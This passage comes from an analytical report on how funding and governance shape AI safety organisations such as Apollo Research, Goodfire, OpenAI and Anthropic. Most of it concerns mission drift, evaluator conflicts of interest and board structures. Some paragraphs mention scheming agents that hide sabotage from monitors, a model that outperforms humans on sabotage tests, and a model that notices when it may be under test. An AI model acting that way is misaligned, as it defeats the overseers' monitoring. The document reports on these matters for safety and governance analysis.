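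If a foundation gave the money to study scheming, the group probably refuses the contract. The foundation will want to see the study when it decides on the next grant, and accepting the contract might look like a breach of faith. But refusing leaves the group dependent on that grant, because after 18 months it has only six months of cash left. If the foundation has lost interest in scheming by then, the study ends anyway and the group has no customers.

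Suppose instead that an investor gave the money and expects $1 million in annual revenue before the next funding round. The contract would meet that target immediately, while the study would bring in no revenue. Even if the founders believe the study matters more, they might take the contract and drop the study without being ordered to, reasoning that they can return to it later if the company survives.

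Apollo's structure allows another option. If a donor pays $1 million a year for the four researchers, the group can hire four engineers with the contract money and do both the research and the contract work. This works only while a donor is willing to subsidise research at a company that also has investors, and while managers don't move the researchers to contract work whenever the customer has a deadline.

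Hobbhahn would base the choice on what the group could learn from the monitoring work. The contract might advance the research on scheming if the customer let the group study thousands of real cases of agents misbehaving, but it would not if the work was mostly connecting the tool to the customer's other software.

### Do customers want protection from rare catastrophes?

Customers can easily see whether a tool stops the failures they already have. They have much less reason to pay for protection against something that may never happen, especially if most of the damage would fall on other people.

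Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 accidental errors and one attempt at sabotage. One monitor catches 99% of the accidents but misses the sabotage, so it catches 98.9% of all incidents. Another catches the sabotage but only 95% of the accidents, or about 95% of all incidents. The customer will probably prefer the first, although a safety researcher would choose the second. A scheming model would also try to look normal, so the customer might never learn that the first monitor had missed the sabotage.

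Hobbhahn replies that the same system can serve both purposes, and that a mission-driven company will build in protection that customers do not ask for. This is plausible for monitoring, because adding a check for sabotage may cost little once the system exists. But the company has to pay for that work itself, and a competitor that skips it can charge less.

A commenter on the essay raised a different problem, that "safety monitors" may be tools that make AI reliable enough for commercial use, which any AI company's product team would want to build anyway. Hobbhahn answered that good monitors might make commercial AI more useful but were unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time. The commenter replied that more useful products would also make developing the underlying models more profitable. Hobbhahn's answer covers the direct effect on research but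 not this indirect one. The effect of a small company like Apollo is probably slight, but it would grow with the company's success.

### How a company could talk itself into drifting

Hobbhahn calls mission drift "getting pulled sideways" and gives examples close to Apollo's business. A company that sells safety tests to labs may find that the labs will pay more for tests of what a model can do, or for environments for training it. A company that builds monitors might find that customers prefer to use them to measure performance. Or a company may find that the labs are too small a market and start making ordinary business software.

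Hobbhahn says he worries about motivated reasoning, because almost every commercial decision comes with an argument that it helps safety in the long run. For example, selling training environments might pay for more safety research, and building monitors for ordinary errors might teach a team to build better ones for scheming. He thinks such arguments are sometimes right, which makes it harder to reject the wrong ones.

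Another commenter on his essay made this kind of argument. Successful start-ups often change their product at least once, so the commenter advised founders to build whatever sells first and return to safety later with more money and staff. This is sensible business advice, but by the time the company returned to safety, it would have customers to keep, employees hired for the first product, and investors who had paid for shares in that business.

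Hobbhahn relies mainly on founders who care about the mission to prevent drift. This is a weak answer to his worry, since such people are the most likely to need a safety argument before they drift. Kokotajlo's board seat helps more, because he is independent of the company and has less reason to accept a convenient argument. But he can only judge what reaches the board, and many small changes of direction would never be brought to it.

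Apollo's research does not appear to have drifted much so far. In December 2026 the company published work on which training pressures make misaligned traits more common in a model, a basic question about scheming with no obvious connection to selling Watcher. But Apollo converted less than a year ago, and early investors seldom expect much revenue that soon.

### When the lab pays its examiner

Apollo asks the labs to pay for its tests, so it has a financial reason not to upset them. Two months before it converted, it published rules for handling this conflict of interest in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo charges a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the results. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it tests, and it keeps employees with a financial interest in a lab out of that lab's evaluation.

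These rules should prevent a lab from buying a particular result, but they do less to protect Apollo from the pressure to win repeat business. If one lab supplied 30% of Apollo's revenue, Apollo would know that a harsh report might lose it the next contract, even if nobody said so. Watcher could increase this pressure, because Apollo plans to sell it first to companies that lead in building or using agents, which could include labs whose models Apollo tests. The published rules do not mention product sales to those labs, or investors who also own shares in them.

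Apollo argues in its defence that evaluators should earn a fair price, as they do in established industries. If labs paid nothing, only groups with generous donors could do the work. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab still needs its cooperation.

In November 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the lab accepts no payment apart from computing, equipment and workspace. Refusing a fee removed one source of influence, but OpenAI still approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI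 Foundation's board.

Apollo joined the same programme with a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

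Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, argued that auditors need real access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". His objection applies to both paid and unpaid evaluators, because the lab defines the job either way.

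Apollo then criticised OpenAI in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo also said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible evaluation of this kind. An evaluator afraid of losing the lab's business would probably have kept quiet. But neither NPR nor EconoTimes reports whether OpenAI is paying Apollo for the pilot, and complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging finding about a model. Apollo's two planned reports on the pilot will be a harder test of its willingness to criticise OpenAI.

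Apollo Research's reports on individual models are also fairly frank. It gave two warnings about Google's Argon model that a company trying only to please a customer would have left out. Apollo found that Argon misbehaved less than earlier models, but trusted this result less because Argon mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Argon also outperformed humans on Apollo's tests of sabotage ability and scored close to the maximum, so Apollo could no longer estimate the limit of that ability with much confidence.

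The tests can still be too short. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. An honest evaluator may find little in that time, and the lab can then publish a reassuring result without having influenced anyone's judgement.

### Goodfire and the labs that want its tools

Hobbhahn cites Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, as one example of a company that sells AGI safety products. Anthropic is among its investors. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

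OpenAI's interest in Goodfire supports Hobbhahn's prediction that demand for safety tools will rise as AI becomes more capable. It also supports his worry about leaving safety to the market, since that interest grew after something had gone wrong. OpenAI also considered buying the whole company, not just its product, and a sale might have made Goodfire's methods unavailable to other labs.

Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. Mowshowitz treats the refusal as evidence about its motives. Turning down more than $5 billion is unusual for a company that cares only about money, but Goodfire's owners may also have expected their shares to be worth more later. Staying independent serves both aims because it lets Goodfire sell to every lab.

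It joined OpenAI's evaluation programme instead. Goodfire's researchers will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though they will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a tool that finds faults in a training run can also help a lab train a more capable model. Goodfire's work is therefore a better example than Apollo's of a product whose safety benefits are hard to separate from its commercial ones.

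Anthropic's investment creates a further conflict, because Goodfire is now examining the models of Anthropic's main rival. Apollo's rules would bar it from taking investment from Anthropic while testing Anthropic's models, but would not clearly bar it from doing so while testing OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on disclosing conflicts, so OpenAI has at least recognised the general problem.

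Altman took a particular interest in the research of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* calls that research controversial. Disagreement over a research method is not evidence that investors or customers have changed the company's direction, but a lab willing to spend billions on one line of work gives a start-up a strong reason to pursue it.

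### Do safety start-ups usually fail their mission?

OpenAI and Anthropic are good reasons to worry about a safety group that wants to build the most powerful AI, but weaker reasons to worry about a company that sells monitors. Some critics say that companies founded to make AI safe almost always make things worse, and they usually point to these two. Both train frontier models, which requires billions of dollars and puts them in direct competition with other labs. OpenAI was also a nonprofit when it decided that it needed that much money.

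Conjecture is a closer comparison because it was small and sold software. Its research disappointed, but it did not become a frontier lab. Whether its mission failed depends on whether the aim was to produce good research or to avoid adding to the danger from AI. Anthropic is just as hard to classify. Critics see its part in speeding up AI development as a failure, while supporters see its refusal of the Pentagon's terms as a success.

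The critics' list also leaves out most of the field. Three failures would be half of six start-ups but only a tenth of thirty. Famous companies are easier to remember than start-ups that quietly became ordinary software businesses, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the list suggests. The comparison should also include nonprofits. Redwood's early projects disappointed even though it had no investors, and a grant-funded group that does useless work for five years attracts much less attention than a company that changes its mission. Apollo has been a PBC for less than a year, which is too short to count it as a success or a failure.

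## How the companies compare

The table sets out the six organisations as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Main funders | Voting control | Hiring | Revenue | Change in safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | One foundation, Coefficient Giving | Nonprofit board | Up to 15 researchers, then 10 by March 2023 | Grants only | None known |
| Conjecture | Individual investors and venture capital | Founders, as Omega understood it | From 4 to at least 22 in about 18 months | Small early products | None known |
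| OpenAI | Donors, then Microsoft, then many large investors | Nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | About 770 staff by November 2023 | Product sales, below its spending in 2024 | Safety team reportedly short of promised processors; release rules loosened in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Safety donors and FTX, then Google, Amazon, funds and the public | Founders hold 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects most directors | From about 160 in mid-2023 to 5,300 | Over $60 billion a year | Unconditional pause dropped in February 2026; next model delayed in November |
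| Safe Superintelligence | Venture capital, Alphabet and Nvidia | Undisclosed, probably the founders | About 50 staff after two and a half years | None | No formal change, but less certain about having no product |
| Apollo Research | Grants until 2026, then investors as well | Undisclosed; one of three directors represents the mission | Five hires in six months of 2024 | Fees for testing, and a new product | None known |

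Only OpenAI and Anthropic have clearly loosened a safety commitment. Training frontier models might have contributed more to this than taking investment did, but the two companies had also made the promises that were hardest to keep. Redwood never had to decide whether to pause a frontier model because it never had one.

### Grants, investors and products

Conjecture and Redwood are the most useful pair for judging the effect of investors. Both hired before they had strong results, so investors cannot fully explain early hiring.

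Fast hiring alone does not predict trouble. Conjecture's headcount doubled about every seven months between late 2021 and mid-2023, and Anthropic's doubled about every eight months between mid-2023 and November 2026. Conjecture began its period with four people and no results, while Anthropic began with 160 people, an established research programme and a model to sell. Their histories support the advice to find a direction before hiring.

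Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no product deadlines, but it publishes no safety results to compare. Apollo and Redwood make a fairer comparison between selling and not selling, because both study untrustworthy AI and neither trains frontier models. Apollo has criticised OpenAI despite charging fees for its work, but it has had investors for less than a year.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales developed their theory of amoral drift, a company's slide towards profit, for listed companies with many small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory to private AI companies. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. A nonprofit board or a trust can stop shareholders from pushing the directors towards profit, but employees and technology partners can still do so.

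The chapter calls these people and companies superstakeholders, meaning "stakeholders given significant stakes in the startup's future profits". Like ordinary shareholders, they can vote, sue or sell, but they can also stop working or withdraw computing power, and the company may not survive without them.

Start-ups are short of cash, and banks rarely lend to businesses with such uncertain prospects, so start-ups pay scarce researchers and suppliers partly in shares. This changes the recipients' incentives. Suppose an early release has an 80% chance of doubling a company's value and a 20% chance of ruining it. An employee who receives only a salary gains little from the release and might lose a job, but one who also has $2 million in shares would have $3.2 million on average, and may want to take the risk.

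The chapter gives several reasons why AI companies are especially exposed:

- They depend unusually heavily on a few skilled people and on computing power from large technology companies. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.
- AI researchers can easily find another job, so fear of redundancy does little to make them cautious.
- Their shares can gain value very quickly. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, an increase of 176% (the chapter says nearly 300%).
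- The partners' own share prices depend partly on the AI companies. Microsoft's shares fell when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

The theory explains Altman's return well, but that episode is not an independent test because the chapter was partly built around it. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about how the board misjudged its position. The theory fits OpenAI's earlier history less well, because the company's leaders already wanted to scale up before the superstakeholders became involved.

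Anthropic is a better test, because the chapter predicted drift there before most of the relevant events. The company did drop its unconditional promise to pause, but there is no public evidence that employees or suppliers asked it to. Amazon, a supplier and large shareholder, warned the US government about Anthropic's models, and the warning cost Anthropic sales. Anthropic also delayed its next model, although its employees owned a large stake in the company.

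Some employees, such as Kokotajlo at OpenAI, have acted against their financial interests too. The theory is therefore more convincing about the power staff and suppliers have than about how they will use it.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics of AI companies think neither the founders' intentions nor the legal structure makes much difference. They start by accepting Anthropic's case for working at the frontier, then argue that staying there takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which only large technology companies and very rich investors can pay for.

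The labs' funders have to justify the expense to their shareholders. A cloud company would be reluctant to spend billions on a model that its developer might withhold for the good of humanity. It could instead fund a less cautious lab or build its own. A lab that wants to keep its computing power must therefore act as if it cared only about profit. Otherwise, it falls behind and a more commercial company replaces it.

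Critics argue that unusual corporate structures and voluntary safety policies last only until they become expensive. They accept that profit and safety often coincide, since customers want reliable models. But they think the two conflict in a race, when being first is worth so much that a company will accept a larger risk of releasing something unsafe.

If superstakeholders are the problem, a company could try paying its staff and suppliers in some other way. That would not help against amoral drift, in which competition removes every lab that puts safety before profit.

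OpenAI's history supports much of the argument, because it changed its structure each time it needed more money. Anthropic's dependence on investors is harder to reconcile with the argument. In November 2026, investors put more than $100 billion into a company whose founders they could not outvote. SSI also raised about $8 billion without any sales, although nobody outside the company knows whether its research is at the frontier.

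The argument's supporters can reasonably reply that Anthropic's caution has done the company little harm, and that decisions such as restricting Mythos also brought publicity. But if every sacrifice counts as good marketing, no evidence could disprove the argument. A real test would be a safety decision that endangered a lab's place at the frontier, and none of the documented decisions came close to doing that.

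If the argument is right, AI companies should also oppose strict regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, gives this mixed support. It describes Anthropic's engagement with safety laws as generally positive, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile. OpenAI, for instance, opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, because a company that already has expensive safety procedures may gain from a law that forces its rivals to adopt them.

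### Four companies with weaker promises to pause

The same report documents that four companies with very different owners have all weakened their promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's structure alone can explain this pattern.

| | Owners and control | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Pause depends mostly on competitors |
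| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Release only models with "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | Put development or release on hold | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Listed company that its founder controls | Stop at the "critical" threshold | "Develop with mitigations" |

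OpenAI's retreat is only partial, because it still says it would halt development of a model that reached its own "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The pattern suggests that the companies were responding to something they shared, such as competition or the difficulty of writing workable rules for more capable models. It fits the argument about profit-maximisers better than an explanation based on one company's investors. Amoral drift can also explain it, with ordinary shareholders pressing Google and Meta and superstakeholders pressing the other two, but this requires two mechanisms to produce the same result.

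Companies may also have copied each other. One of the Index's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Yet OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause. Meta made its change in April 2026, so Anthropic could have influenced it.

Between 2024 and 2026, all four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic had therefore moved a long way towards military work before it refused the Pentagon's terms.

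### Grades for safety practices

The Index compares companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A+ worth 4.3.

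| | Overall score | Governance | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | D | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 0 |

The two companies founded with a safety mission rank highest, which is some evidence against the view that such companies end up no better than their competitors. But their lead is small in existential safety, the area that matters most to their founders, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Both received a D+ in this area, and the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at either.

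These grades cannot show that an unusual structure makes a company safer, because the governance grade already includes credit for structure. Averaging the other five letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. Anthropic still leads, but OpenAI, which is under nonprofit control, scores almost the same as Google DeepMind, a division of Google. Elon Musk's xAI shows the risk of relying on legal form. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status 13 months later, yet still described itself as one in court in 2025.

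The overall grade is also slow to reflect important changes. Anthropic received a C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, although it had dropped its unconditional pause in between. The reviewers criticised the change but still ranked its safety framework highest, at B-, because it was the most detailed. The institute gave the reviewers a summer 2025 description of Anthropic's structure, which mentioned five trustees and a way for stockholders to override them but predated the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

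The institute says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on the companies it grades, to counter the rewards for putting profit first. Independent experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses what they grade. It also campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, and one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire.

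Reviewers can give more credit to companies that disclose more. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and cannot assess, for example, how much a company spends to protect its models from theft. The Index therefore compares public commitments better than it measures how safely people work inside each company.

### How much safety research companies publish

The Future of Life Institute based its count of safety papers on a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which it extended. The count includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI, but not papers on ordinary factual errors.

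Anthropic published seven such papers in 2023, 11 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and eight in the first five months of 2026. Its safety research grew after it took money from Google and Amazon, as supporters of raising capital would expect, but much more slowly than the company did. Even if Anthropic's staff in spring 2026 was only half its November size, the company was publishing about a sixth as many safety papers per employee as in 2023. Most of the new staff presumably build, sell or run products, so the drop does not mean its safety researchers became less productive.

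OpenAI kept publishing safety research after it dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. The list has 12 of its papers from that year, nine from 2025 and five from early 2026. Some of the later papers may report work that the team had already started. Google DeepMind, which has no safety charter of its own, published more of the listed papers than OpenAI over the whole period, although it employs many more researchers than a typical start-up.

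A count of papers gives a short experiment the same weight as three years of work. It also leaves out safety work that never becomes a paper, such as the security fixes Anthropic's staff made during the November delay.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares companies and universities more broadly. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They divided credit for joint papers according to where the authors worked.

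The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability (16%) than the universities did (12%). They concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses or problems after release, such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

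The differences by topic suggest commercial influence more strongly than the totals do. Companies devoted about 1.6% of their papers to accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors, which was twice the universities' share. Their share for misinformation was only about a third of the universities'. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, while research on misinformation may mainly produce bad publicity. However, the company figures are based on 24 papers about accuracy and eight about misinformation, which the researchers found by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

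The study attributes the neglect of some topics to both commercial incentives and the companies' concern with existential risk. These two causes mean very different things for a safety start-up. Anthropic's founders set out to work on alignment, so concentrating on it keeps their promise, even if other researchers would prefer more work on today's harms. A better test of investor influence would compare each company's research topics before and after it raised money. The version of *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* published in IEEE Access in 2026 uses the same set of papers.

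Headcounts could show effort that publications miss. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats perhaps 400, so even if they all worked at Anthropic, they would be less than a tenth of its present staff. But this was a columnist's rough estimate, and it depends on which jobs count as safety work. The Index's questionnaire does not settle the matter, because the companies answered it themselves and their employees might have answered differently.

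### Why the cases cannot isolate a cause

The six organisations differ in funding, control, size, products, closeness to the frontier and leadership. With as many possible causes as cases, almost any explanation will fit. No grant-funded organisation in the group trains frontier models, so the comparison cannot show whether one would have kept a promise that Anthropic dropped. If the argument about profit-maximisers is right, such a lab could not survive, but the absence of one also makes the argument hard to test.

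The events also overlap in time. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic gained money, staff, customers and far more capable models, and faced stronger competitors. It might have dropped the pause because customers had made stopping too expensive, because rivals had caught up, or because its staff had learned that the original tests did not work. The public sequence of events would be the same in each case.

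Differences between the companies may also reflect who chooses to work at them and fund them. If cautious researchers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, the two companies will look more different even if neither structure changes anyone's behaviour. Investors who care about safety may likewise choose a company that was already careful.

The best-known cases are also unusual. OpenAI attracts attention partly because its board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. If a board quietly persuaded its chief executive to delay a model, or investors quietly persuaded a board to release one, there would be little public record. Studying only the public disputes could therefore make governance look weaker or stronger than it usually is.

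Safety research probably makes up a larger share of frontier labs' papers than of their work, because the labs publish little of the research that makes their models more capable. Even a complete list of publications would therefore not show how a company divides its effort.

Apollo may eventually provide cleaner evidence, because its funding changed on a definite date, 20 January 2026. Researchers could classify its work before and after that date and compare it with the work of groups that stayed nonprofits, such as Redwood. They would need several years of papers, and they would have to account for Apollo choosing to convert when demand for its tests was already growing. Its work might have shifted towards what customers wanted even without the conversion.

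## Governance arrangements proposed in response

Lawyers, critics and the companies themselves have proposed ways to keep a safety start-up committed to its purpose. Most would take some power away from people who might divert the company from that purpose. How well these proposals work depends partly on whether those people can take the power back.

### Giving outsiders control

The best-known proposal gives control of the company to people with no financial stake in it, to protect it from shareholders who want more profit. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are both examples. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, uses the term Aligned Structuring for the wider idea of dividing control and profits so that the public interest comes first when a company develops and releases AI. A company can do this by giving control to outsiders (whom he calls alignment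 stewards), capping its investors' profits, or adopting a legal form such as the public benefit corporation.

Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, sets two tests for the structure. It must improve decisions at many companies, including ordinary ones, and this benefit must outweigh the harm from putting off investors and talented staff.

Weiss doubts that stewards have enough leverage to pass the first test. Venture capitalists usually invest in stages, so a start-up that is running out of cash needs their goodwill whatever is in its charter. A cloud company can withhold computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave. He imagines a start-up controlled by a steward who cares only about the net benefit to society. A safety feature would raise the social value of its product by 10 but make it slightly less profitable. The start-up's only investor threatens to stop funding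 it unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing that funding would close the company.

| Social value without the feature | Social value with it | What the steward does | Society's loss from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| -15 | -5 | Lets the company close | None |
| -5 | 5 | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases the product without the feature | 10 |

In the last case, the steward has a good reason to give in, because a product worth 5 is better for society than a closed company. So a board that yields to an investor may be neither corrupt nor insincere. Only a steward who refused all avoidable risk could ignore the threat, and that steward would also block useful products.

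Weiss's example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. But closing the company would destroy the investor's stake, while the safety feature would only slightly reduce its profit, so a steward who held firm might win. The outcome depends on which side could better withstand a breakdown in negotiations. In November 2023, Microsoft could have hired OpenAI's staff, while the nonprofit's board had no way to replace them. Anthropic now has enough cash to depend much less on any one investor than the start-up in the example does.

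Weiss also doubts that outside stewards know enough about the technology, and warns that misunderstanding it may lead them to make bad decisions, just as the desire to get rich may lead founders to do so. A steward who distrusts the founders might even block a safe product after they have correctly explained that it is safe. Outsiders should do best when a system is simple but its social effects are hard to foresee, such as a music recommender that might narrow people's tastes. They should do worst when the danger is obvious but the engineering is difficult, as with an AI that selects targets for nuclear missiles.

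Frontier models seem difficult in both ways, so Weiss's doubt applies to Anthropic's trustees and to most of the directors they have chosen. But founders' knowledge protects the public only if they are willing to act on it, and the people who understand a danger best may have the most to lose from a delay. Giving the board its own technical evaluators would help more than leaving the decision to the founders.

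He thinks special legal forms add little, because directors of ordinary Delaware companies already have wide discretion to be cautious. A start-up that wants a stronger check could sign a contract giving a safety-minded shareholder a veto over certain decisions, which the founders could not cancel alone. Delaware explicitly allows such contracts, but its courts have not settled how they fit with directors' duties.

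Weiss concludes that Aligned Structuring is "fragile" and that regulators should not treat it as an industry standard. In a shorter article for ECGI, a European institute for research on corporate governance, he suggests that it may work better as publicity than as enforcement. He expects it to cost most start-ups money, because investors will pay less for shares with weaker rights, but he thinks "celebrity" companies can adopt it without this loss. OpenAI and Anthropic's very large funding rounds fit this prediction. The much less famous Apollo also turned away money when it raised funds with a mission director on its board, but having one mission director in three is a mild form of Aligned Structuring.

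### Could guardians do too much?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the paper behind Jesse Fried's remarks to Fortune, Fried and Reiter (2026) make a different criticism. They accept the usual worry that mission guardians will give in to investors, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and they have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. Guardians can then harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

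The main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and protected the company's social mission, but kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

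Ben & Jerry's independent board tried to end an Israeli company's sales of the ice cream, which led Unilever in 2022 to give that company everything it needed to keep selling it permanently. Unilever later moved the brand into a separate business, Magnum, which then cut back the board. CFO Brew (2026) reports that Magnum accused the board's chair of serious misconduct and declared her ineligible to serve. Co-founder Ben Cohen said Magnum was destroying the social mission it claimed to enhance.

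Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly wiped out investors by dismissing Altman, but he returned, and safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. They conclude that guardians "can be worse than useless".

This reading of OpenAI assumes the board acted for safety, but the directors talked mainly about honesty and oversight. Sutskever also gave another reason for leaving. In both companies, the guardians' plans backfired because someone else had more practical power. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft. The cases therefore support Weiss's point about informal power at least as well as the claim that guardians have too much power. Fried and Reiter found only three companies of this kind, so two failures do not establish a failure rate. Fried discloses that he was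 an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Fried and Reiter propose the kill switch that Anthropic once had, which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They expect the threat of removal to discourage reckless decisions. They also think investors would be unlikely to use the switch if humanity were really in danger, but this is optimistic, because investors and guardians would probably disagree about whether the danger was real. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect the public.

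Anthropic no longer fits the paper's description. According to NPR, investors cannot dissolve its trust on their own, because doing so now requires all seven founders as well as a shareholder majority. At OpenAI, holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the nonprofit foundation can remove up to a third of the directors within 12 months, but the foundation can immediately appoint replacements.

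### Foundation-owned companies and Etsy

Companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark, provide more encouraging evidence about insulated boards. McDonnell and Rozenshtein summarise research that generally finds them as profitable as ordinary companies, with somewhat less risk and more stability. The evidence on their social effects is thinner, but suggests that they do at least as well as other companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that they seem to do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". Anthropic's trustees may find it difficult to think this way because they serve one-year terms and have often left quickly.

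A famous example is the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose foundation appoints a majority of its directors and uses its income to pay for medical research, diabetes care and other good causes. Fried and Reiter point out that all this spending depends on the company's profits. The Hershey Trust, which has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate company, likewise exists to pay for a school. Neither purpose requires giving up a profitable product to protect the public, which people hope OpenAI's foundation would do. Bosch and Patagonia also serve wider purposes, but they have no outside investors to disappoint.

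The research therefore weakens the claim that insulated boards run companies badly, but provides little evidence about whether they would choose safety over profit. OpenAI's resemblance to Novo Nordisk may even be worrying, because OpenAI's foundation owns shares worth well over $100 billion and can spend the proceeds on charity. Delaying a model could therefore leave the foundation with less to give.

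Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, relied on a social certification instead of a controlling owner. In 2012 the nonprofit B Lab certified it as a B Corporation, a label for companies with high social and environmental standards. Etsy listed its shares in 2015. Two years later, after an activist hedge fund publicly criticised its spending, the board replaced the chief executive and cut more than a fifth of the staff. B Lab required Etsy to become a benefit corporation to keep the label. Etsy declined in November 2017 and let its certification lapse.

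The timing suggests that investor pressure mattered, although the hedge fund had attacked Etsy's costs and converting would have been a legal burden in any case. Etsy resembles the companies in Hart and Zingales's theory because public shareholders could vote out its board. B Lab could withdraw its label but had no power over who ran Etsy. Anthropic's shareholders cannot vote out its board, so Etsy's case is less of a warning for Anthropic than for a small safety start-up that lists ordinary shares and relies on a label or a promise.

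### Limiting investors' returns

A profit cap is meant to give investors less reason to take risks with public safety. Weiss argues that it often fails to influence the investors who matter most. Generative AI start-ups raised 89.7% of their 2023 funding in deals that involved corporate investors. Such investors often want early access to technology or a customer for their cloud services, and a profit cap doesn't limit those benefits. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns above strategic aims.

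A cap on returns can also discourage investment in safety. Weiss imagines a company worth $100 million with two equal owners, Romeo and Juliette. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or to lower it to $90 million because of its cost. On average the company gains $5 million, so Juliette, whose returns are uncapped, expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. Whether Romeo supports it depends on his cap.

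| Romeo's cap | If the feature fails | If it succeeds | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
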